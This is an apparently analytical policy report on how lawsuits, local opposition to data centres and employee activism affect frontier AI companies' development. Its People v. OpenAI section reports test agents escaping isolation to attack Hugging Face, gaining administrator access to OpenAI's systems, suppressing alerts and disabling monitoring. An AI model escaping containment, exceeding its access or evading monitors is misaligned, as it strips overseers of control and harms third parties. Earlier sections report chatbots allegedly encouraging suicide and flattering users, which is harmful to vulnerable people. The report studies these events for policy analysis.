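The defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they also settled four other cases. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expects prolonged litigation because settlements leave the legal questions undecided.

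### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and coached him towards suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. The Raines also allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google. If a court held OpenAI liable on that ground, it would be judging how the company tests models as well as how its chatbot behaved.

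The Raines say that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal. California law has a second test of defective design. Once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, and the jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible. For a chatbot, that could mean comparing ways of training it. Weil doubts that courts would make that comparison under negligence law.

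OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 filing, it said Adam had broken its terms of use, had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, and had received more than 100 suggestions from the chatbot to seek help. A jury has yet to weigh these arguments about causation.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, under a single court in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the claims as psychological harm from a chatbot that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, brought many of the cases. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the group had brought a dozen complaints against OpenAI by October 2026, when it filed four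 more.

Some suits concern harm to people who never used the chatbot. One alleges that ChatGPT contributed to a man's decision to kill his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause that case. In another, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence may become harder to make as similar cases accumulate.

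One court has already issued an order, but it applied only to a single customer's account and did not change the model. A woman said ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge told OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended for about three weeks, until the next hearing.

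States have also sued AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, calling ChatGPT a defective product and a public nuisance, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. Bloomberg's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that Kentucky has sued Character.AI, asking for a permanent injunction, penalties and the surrender of profits. On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix explain that these states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and breaking a pledge to devote more of its compute to safety research. Iowa added a separate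 claim over the testing of autonomous agents, and a month later California made such testing the centre of its own case.

### What the companies changed, and when

Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products repeatedly while these suits were pending. Some of the changes came too early for the suits to have caused them.

| Date | Change | Type of change | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Character.AI makes its model less suggestive for minors and adds warnings and a crisis-line notice | Post-training and interface | The week Garcia sued |
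| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for under-18s | Post-training | Days after a second suit, in Texas |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o flatter users | Post-training | Four months before Raine |
| August 2025 | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default | New model | 19 days before Raine |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls | Interface | A month after Raine |
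| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5's replies to people in distress and adds to its standard pre-release tests | Post-training and testing | Two months after Raine |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Use | 13 months after Garcia |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages and restricting likely minors | Use | Five months after Raine |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Use | Nearly six months after Raine |

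The evidence for a link between lawsuits and product changes is strongest for parental controls. OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued and delivered them about a month later. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke to Altman about the suit and said he was "encouraged" by the company's actions.

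But OpenAI faced pressure from many others at the same time. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025, and a Senate committee heard from Garcia and Matthew Raine five days later. Meta was not a defendant in these families' cases, yet in late August 2025 it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide and self-harm with teenagers. By then, Reuters had published some of Meta's internal rules and a senator had opened an investigation. This suggests that OpenAI might have made similar changes without the Raine lawsuit, though perhaps later. The lawsuits also helped create the wider pressure, since the parents who testified were well known because they had sued.

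The evidence that lawsuits caused OpenAI to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT is weak. OpenAI had already tried to retire the model when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying customers within days because users were upset. When OpenAI finally withdrew it, the company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Other companies could still build on versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer service. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI less willing to keep an old model that was attracting claims, but newer models had largely replaced it by then.

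The October 2025 update matters more to development. According to OpenAI's own evaluation, the retrained GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company also added emotional dependence on the chatbot and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis, to its standard tests for future models. A new pre-release test belongs on the fourth step of the scale. However, OpenAI had said publicly three weeks before the Raines sued that it was working with doctors to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, so the suit may have sped up that work but can't have started it.

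Character.AI made the largest concession on how its product is used when it stopped teenagers from having open-ended chats with its characters. The company said under-18s were less than a tenth of its users, so it could keep serving the rest. It also isn't a frontier developer, so its decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google would react to a demand to delay a model.

Compensation alone is unlikely to force such a delay. If OpenAI paid $10 million in each of 20 cases, the total would be $200 million, or 0.4% of the $50 billion it has committed to compute for 2026. The number of possible future claims should worry the company more. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them will come to no harm, and many may get useful advice, but a verdict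 that made causation easier to prove would expose OpenAI to far larger costs.

### People v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the way it develops models. The state's case centres on a cyberattack during internal testing, before OpenAI had released the models involved.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

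California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames OpenAI's decisions for the attack and rejects talk of "rogue" AI. Bonta's main allegations are that:

- OpenAI knew its models could act deceptively and destructively, but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- It deliberately leaves out or removes, during training and experiments, the safeguards that it builds into its released models.
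- It missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.
- It has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports.
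- Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access.
- It answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Removing safeguards, as the second allegation describes, can be part of a sensible test, because a company that wants to know whether a model can hack has to test it without the filters that would make it refuse. The harder question for OpenAI is why it ran models without those filters where they could reach the internet, and why nobody noticed for so long.

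Bonta relies on two laws. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It allows the state to treat a company's safety promises as statements to customers, which may be deceptive if the company doesn't keep them. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. If the court accepts this argument, voluntary safety plans would become partly enforceable, and companies could respond by keeping their promises or making fewer of them.

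The second law, on public nuisance, fits California's case better than Florida's. Courts have disagreed about whether selling a harmful product can be a nuisance, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson on that ground. California is complaining about an activity on OpenAI's own systems that allegedly spilled over and endangered other people. That is closer to the traditional example of a factory whose fumes drift across a town, though a judge would still have to decide that future tests are dangerous enough to affect the public as a whole.

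The state asks for an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of related profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The penalties could be trivial or large, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counts once against each defendant, the penalties total $400,000. Headwaters Wire reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions in the attack, and counting each action the same way would bring the total to about $88 million. Misleading statements could add far more. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted individual misleading communications as violations.

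An injunction would affect development more directly. It could require OpenAI to isolate its tests, monitor its agents continuously or report losses of control, perhaps with supervision by an outside monitor. The state can also get an order more easily than a private claimant in federal court can. When a Californian public body enforces a law that provides for injunctions and will probably win, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could rebut that presumption, for example by showing that the restrictions would stop it from finding dangerous abilities before release.

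### What OpenAI had already changed

OpenAI says that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that company spokesman Drew Pusateri described an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and said OpenAI would keep cooperating with Bonta's office. He pointed to published technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards. The court should be able to test the claim of openness relatively easily by comparing what OpenAI published with what it knew.

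On 26 August, OpenAI announced more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. These are changes to testing, so they belong on the fourth step, but the lawsuit didn't cause them because it was filed almost three months later. The most obvious cause is the attack itself, since OpenAI had an interest in stopping its agents from breaking into its own research systems as well as other people's. The company was also under pressure from a group of attorneys general, who demanded answers that same month, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Fear of liability may have affected how much OpenAI did, but nobody outside the company can yet tell.

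According to the complaint, as reported by Headwaters Wire, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September 2026 and ended it on 1 October. The pause began two days after the New York Times and the BBC reported further intrusions by OpenAI's agents, and five days before Bonta served his subpoena. These dates are equally consistent with a response to bad publicity and an internal safety review. It would be a rare case of a frontier company interrupting training, but a six-day pause probably changed little unless OpenAI used it to alter how it trains.

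The changes didn't satisfy Bonta. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites this in his complaint as evidence of continuing danger. A decision on the merits is probably a long way off, since the case was less than three weeks old in early December and defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the papers.

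### What part civil society played

The plaintiff in *People v. OpenAI* is the state, which has subpoena powers and public lawyers that campaigners lack. The attack prompted the case, and OpenAI's own disclosures contributed. Nothing in the complaint suggests that a campaign prompted it.

However, campaigners had already helped make OpenAI a concern for Attorney General Bonta. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned him to intervene over the company's charitable assets, and the Raine suit brought him into talks with Altman that September. The complaint also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about an irreversible loss of control. This may be the kind of indirect influence McCann describes, but it is hard to show that Bonta would have ignored an attack by hundreds of AI agents if none of this had happened.

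Four days before California sued, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court and asked for much more than the state would. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

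Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own words. It quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also lists intrusions and other unauthorised acts by AI agents, some of them Anthropic's. The nonprofits argue that companies which expect catastrophe and cannot reliably control their systems must stop building stronger ones.

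Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, a limit that has applied to private parties since 2004. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from the companies' models. This is a serious argument, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a doctors' association could sue an insurer after spending staff time countering a policy that threatened its mission. But that case concerned one company's rule about patient referrals, and a judge may well think that legislators should decide whether to halt an entire industry's research, especially when much of the feared harm has yet to happen.

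### Orders that would reach development

The first useful sign would be a decision that California's case can proceed on its claims about testing, not just those about allegedly misleading statements. A ruling limited to the statements would allow OpenAI to keep testing the same way as long as it described its methods accurately. Allowing the testing claims to proceed would support Kierans and colleagues' view that existing law covers risks inside the laboratory, though through different legal rules.

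A final injunction would be stronger evidence if it survived an appeal and set conditions that OpenAI had to meet before testing or training a dangerous model. It wouldn't bind other companies, but they would have reason to follow it because Bonta could bring the same claims against them.

In Raine, the jury's reasons for finding OpenAI liable would affect model development more than the size of the award. If the jury held OpenAI liable for failing to warn parents, the company could add a warning. If it decided that the training or rushed testing of GPT-4o made the design defective, developers in future cases would have to defend how they trained and tested their models.

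If the nonprofits won an order stopping even one training run, it would have the largest effect, but that is also the least likely outcome. California's case is more likely to succeed, but its effect would depend on what the judge orders. If the judge orders only the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI announced in August, the company will find it harder to abandon those measures but will have to change little else.

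## Whether opposition to data centres limits the computing power for training

Local opposition has stopped or slowed dozens of American data centres, but there is little sign so far that it has made any frontier company train less. The industry is adding computing power so quickly that permanently losing a quarter of its new capacity would set it back by less than four months.

### How much opponents have stopped

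In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US data centre projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch's total for all of 2025 was $156 billion.

These totals vary widely. Data Center Watch attributed $98 billion to the second quarter of 2025 alone, which leaves only $58 billion for the rest of that year. The total fell to 45 projects and $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The number of opposition groups more than doubled in early 2026, from 396 to 833, but was only 843 at the next count.

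Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells detailed reports, one of them for $2,500, to people who want to know the political risks of building. It therefore has some reason to make the opposition look strong, though its count may still be right. A bigger problem is that the free summary doesn't explain how the group decides that opposition caused a delay, or separate blocked projects from delayed ones. Its first report, on 2023 to early 2025, listed $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. If the same proportions held in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion total outright. The Next Web's headline, *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*, treats the whole sum as blocked.

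A data centre's cancellation can have several causes. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 250-megawatt project that a developer abandoned in Wake County, North Carolina. Residents had protested and petitioned against it, but the developer blamed delays caused by changes to the zoning rules. The protests may have influenced those changes, or the county may have been revising its rules anyway.

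### Votes and moratoria

Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres on 3 November 2026, and the side that wanted to limit the centres won on 40 measures. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and some other developments. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) counts five full bans and twelve partial ones among the results.

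More than half of the measures on data centres were in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Several Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, a threshold that many planned AI sites would exceed, as MultiState points out. Other measures set conditions. In Janesville, Wisconsin, for example, voters must now approve any project worth more than $450 million on a former car factory site (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). Measures that favoured data centres won only 20.2% of the vote on average.

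Far more places have acted without a public vote. Hunter reports that the DIGS lab at the University of Virginia has reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states. Local governments passed 73 of them in June 2026, 66 in July and 57 in August, but only 28 in September. The most common length is a year, and local governments have extended at least 25. Other counts differ widely. S&P Global cites a July report by the Bipartisan Policy Center that found 54 local moratoria, while ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) includes outright bans in its October total.

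Many of these places had no project to stop. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 without a specific proposal before it, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Superior, Wisconsin, passed one after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, which Superior's officials cannot block. A moratorium where nobody plans to build has no immediate effect on AI companies, but several hundred such moratoriums leave fewer places for a developer that another town has turned away.

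State governments can block data centres across much larger areas than towns can. In July 2026 New York imposed the first statewide moratorium, suspending permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year (Jackson and Bernard 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). Texas matters more to the AI industry because so many companies want to build there. Governor Greg Abbott has ordered an audit of roughly 1,800 projects seeking to connect to the Texas grid, according to Cardinal News. Data centres typically need no federal permit, so these decisions will stay with states and towns unless Congress overrides them.

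### What opponents object to

Most opponents object to a data centre's effects on its surroundings. *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges, 2026), which draws on the DIGS lab's review of more than 700 policies, identifies four main concerns: electricity bills, water, local nuisances such as noise and air pollution, and secrecy. People fear that households will pay for the power lines and power plants that data centres need. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by between 6% and 29% by the end of the decade. In Botetourt County, Virginia, the public learned after a legal fight over undisclosed plans that a proposed Google site would use 2 to 8 million gallons of water a day.

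Any data centre that used as much power and water would provoke the same complaints, even if it only stored tax records. A developer can therefore address many of them without training any less, for instance by paying for its own grid connection or recycling its cooling water.

Some national groups object to the AI industry itself. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, calls the construction boom a power grab by companies trying to put AI into every part of life. The guide adapts a toolkit by the AI Now Institute, whose *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes a law that would halt new data centres nationwide until public protections are in place. Such a law would directly limit the industry's computing power, but companies could still train whatever they liked in their existing data centres.

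It is harder to tell how many ordinary opponents share these aims. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that falling trust in AI and large technology companies feeds local resistance. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points in a few months, but that broader views of AI had barely changed. Growing hostility to AI is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, though existing mistrust may have made people more willing to believe the worst about a proposed site.

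Only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to a survey in Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026). Electricity bills rise across whole regions, and people often oppose projects they expect to be built near them next, so the other 92% do not necessarily object to AI itself.

### Saline and Memphis

Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried and failed to block one of the largest data centres planned for OpenAI. In September 2025 its board voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for the site. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The small township had little prospect of outspending them, and the board settled within weeks.

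The settlement let the project go ahead. In return, the developer accepted limits on noise and water use and promised about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes. OpenAI and Oracle then announced that the site would be part of Stargate, their data centre programme. In December, despite protests and objections, state regulators approved contracts to supply the site with 1.4 gigawatts of electricity, enough for a large city.

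The state announced the project as an investment of more than $7 billion, so $14 million was at most 0.2% of its cost. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, the residents had enough leverage to win a cheap concession but not nearly enough to move the site. Saline now appears on Bridges's list of places with moratoria, but a moratorium doesn't undo a court-approved settlement.

The dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, was over how xAI powered its chips. Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, opened its Colossus data centre there in 2024 and ran it partly on gas turbines without air pollution permits. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces much of today's national movement against data centres to the Black-led groups that fought xAI in Memphis.

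In June 2025 the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, gave xAI the 60 days' notice required before suing under the Clean Air Act. About two weeks later the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines at xAI's data centre, with limits on their emissions. Legal pressure probably helped to bring the turbines under regulation, but it didn't shut down the data centre. For its next site, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and the NAACP challenged those too. By September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers.

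Southaven also shows why a blocked site is weaker evidence of a limit on training than it looks. Peculiar, Missouri, reached the fourth step of the scale in the table of 43 disputes because the town's decision kept a data centre out. But if the developer builds the same data centre in the next county, the decision has changed only the location, and the AI company still trains the models it had planned.

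### The size of the delay

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Suppose opposition removes a fixed share of that new capacity every quarter, for good. The industry keeps growing at the same rate from a lower level, so it reaches any given level late by

delay = 9 months × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share lost)).

| Share of new capacity lost | Delay |
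| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.7 months |
| 10% | 1.4 months |
| 25% | 3.7 months |
| 50% | 9 months |

The table's most important assumption is that nobody builds the lost projects in another county or abroad. That is plainly false for some of them, so the table overstates the delay. It also counts postponed projects as cancelled and assumes that companies can't fit the chips into other buildings. Often they can, and newer chips do more work in the same space. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips.

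Two other assumptions could make the table understate the effect of opposition. The first is that the share lost stays constant. If it grew from quarter to quarter, opposition would slow the growth of computing power. For example, if the doubling time stretched from nine months to twelve, the industry would be nine months behind after three years and would keep falling further behind. The second assumption is that losses are spread evenly over the industry. A company that lost its one large new site while its rivals kept theirs could fall back much further than the average.

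It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. Fortune reports that the largest US technology companies have budgeted $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, which is roughly $360 billion per half-year. Data Center Watch counted $198 billion of projects as disrupted in the first half of the year. Even if all of those projects were lost and would have been on top of that budget, the industry would have lost about 35% of what it meant to build, and the delay would still be under six months.

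The real share is almost certainly much lower. Project values cover several years of spending, many delayed projects will open eventually, and other developers proposed some of them. The values also aren't comparable with each other. Saline's $7 billion for 1.4 gigawatts can't include most of the chips, since a fully equipped gigawatt costs around $50 billion by industry estimates.

Estimates in gigawatts are more useful. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, counted 140 data centres due to open in 2026, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts, and expected 30% to 50% of the projects to be delayed. The causes were power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. If opposition accounted for a third of those delays, which is only a guess, it would affect 10% to 17% of projects. Even if all of the affected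 projects were cancelled, and they were of average size, the growth in computing power would be delayed by 1.4 to 2.4 months.

The industry has kept growing through similar setbacks before. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were delayed. Sales of computing power still kept doubling at about the same pace. Developers planned 16 gigawatts for 2026, nearly triple what they built in 2025, so they could miss half of that target and still build more than the year before.

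Opposition could still have a larger effect later. A large data centre typically takes more than a year to get running after it secures permits, so a refusal in 2026 would affect capacity in 2027 or 2028, and Epoch AI's figures run only to the middle of 2026. TechSpot reports that the projects disrupted in the second quarter amounted to more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. Data Center Watch looks for opposition, so it probably hears about contested projects first, and the share among all new projects should be smaller. But if the whole industry were permanently losing half of its new capacity, the delay would be nine months.

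### Whether less computing power means weaker models

A delay in computing power need not cause an equal delay in capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had usually guessed.

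A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a small amount of work for a large modern data centre. A site the size of Colossus 2 could hold roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022. At 40% of their theoretical speed, these chips would perform that many operations in about four days. Opponents of new data centres are therefore unlikely to make such a run impossible, because the companies already have more than enough chips for it.

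However, Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took only a small part of OpenAI's research computing. A company short of computing power would probably run fewer experiments, and its next model would arrive later or be less capable. If so, data centres still matter on Kaplan's account, but the damage from a shortage would appear in the experiments rather than the final training run, and outsiders would find it much harder to see.

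A company could also protect its research by serving its customers less. If Anthropic had lost a quarter of its computing in 2025, worth about $1.7 billion on Epoch AI's figures, it could have taken the whole cut from the $2.7 billion of computing that served customers, by raising prices and limiting how much customers used the models. That would have hurt its revenue, so it would probably have cut research computing too. But to the extent that companies put research first, opposition to data centres changes how models are used, as many other kinds of pressure do.

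### Evidence of a real constraint

Public figures can't yet separate the effects of opposition from those of slow grid connections and scarce equipment. Four kinds of data would help:

- **Megawatts by project.** Someone would need to publish the capacity of each disrupted project, whether it was blocked or only delayed, and whether the same company built elsewhere within a year or two. Data Center Watch sells project-level data, but dollar totals can't answer this.
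- **Chips without buildings.** If opposition were the limit, companies would have chips that they couldn't install. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned of roughly this in late 2025, but he blamed a shortage of powered buildings in general and not the neighbours.
- **Research budgets.** A company that postponed a training run or cut its experiments for lack of a site might have to tell investors. Anthropic's and other companies' share filings make such an admission more likely than it used to be.
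- **Differences between companies.** If a developer that lost a major site fell behind rivals that hadn't, that would be much better evidence than any industry average.

Many of the moratoria expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, Hunter notes, and local governments will have to extend them, replace them with permanent rules or start accepting proposals. If most choose ordinary zoning rules, developers will have lost about a year in places where many had no plans to build. If several hundred communities adopt permanent bans and Texas imposes a long pause, the share of lost capacity could grow each quarter, and the delay would then exceed a few months.

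## Whether employees and protesters can change what companies train

Employees could stop a training run by refusing to work on it, but there is no public record of that happening at a frontier company. Their best-known campaigns over AI, like the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT, were about what governments may do with finished models. Protesters outside company offices have called for a halt to training, but the companies have continued.

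### Why employees have leverage

A developer can find another town for a rejected data centre more easily than it can replace the people who know how to train a frontier model. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers "individually have a lot of power" because they were in short supply. Belfield, who quotes him, attributed much of the success of early staff campaigns to that shortage. Employees also know things that outsiders don't, such as which tests a team cut short, and can tell managers, journalists or regulators.

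How much employees can win by threatening to resign depends on how long the company would need to replace them. Larkfield, the invented chatbot company, would lose $2 billion by delaying its next model for six months, or about $330 million a month. Suppose 20 engineers demand that delay and threaten to resign. If Larkfield could replace them and lose only one month, it would do better to let them go. Employees who want a six-month delay must be able to cause a longer one by leaving, or also harm the company in another way, such as by causing a scandal.

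OpenAI's staff had power over the company in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was reinstated within days. But they were trying to keep the company on its existing course, and many had a lot of money at stake. Current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares in October 2025. An employee who asks such a company to stop training is also asking colleagues to accept that their shares may be worth less.

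Resigning can even speed up the race to develop frontier AI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because of disagreements over safety, and founded Anthropic, which now trains its own frontier models.

### Google's staff, from Maven to Gemini

In March 2018 the press revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive that "Google should not be in the business of war", and a dozen resigned, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would still finish the existing work, which ran until March 2019, and had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. The staff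 changed what Google worked on, but the Pentagon continued Maven with Palantir and other contractors.

Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to "design or deploy" AI for weapons or surveillance (SiliconANGLE, *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). The word "design" meant that the pledge covered development as well as use, at least on paper. But the pledge changed development only if it stopped Google from training a model it would otherwise have trained, and nobody outside the company knows of such a model.

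Staff came closer to that with Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was building for China. They protested in August 2018, and by the following summer Google had cancelled the project. Members of Congress had also objected, and Dragonfly was a search product, not a large AI model, but Google did abandon it during development. Two of the protesters were already tired of opposing projects one at a time, which they called "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" in an email that Belfield quotes.

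Project Nimbus shows how a contract can keep a company from meeting protesters' demands. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. A Guardian investigation, recounted in Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*, found that the two companies can't suspend the government's access even if it breaks their terms of use. Microsoft had no such clause. In September 2025 it cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some services after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Google employees who protested Nimbus were asking for a breach of contract, which is far more expensive than not renewing one. Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins over Nimbus in April 2024.

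In February 2025, Google deleted its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, less than seven years after making it (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). In April 2026, the company agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the number later reached about a thousand. Google went ahead with the deal and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

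Google's parent company had about 89,000 employees in mid-2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so the share who signed fell from roughly 4.5% to 0.5%. Secrecy may explain some of that fall, since a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues hadn't heard about the deal.

Belfield wrote in 2020 that the future of staff activism would depend on the balance between supply and demand for AI skills and on the unity of the people who have them. Demand for the best researchers held up, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them packages worth more than $100 million. But a former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers generally, and that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Belfield had also noted that few tech workers had unions and that many had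 signed non-disclosure agreements. The remaining bargaining power probably belongs to a small group of very well-paid people.

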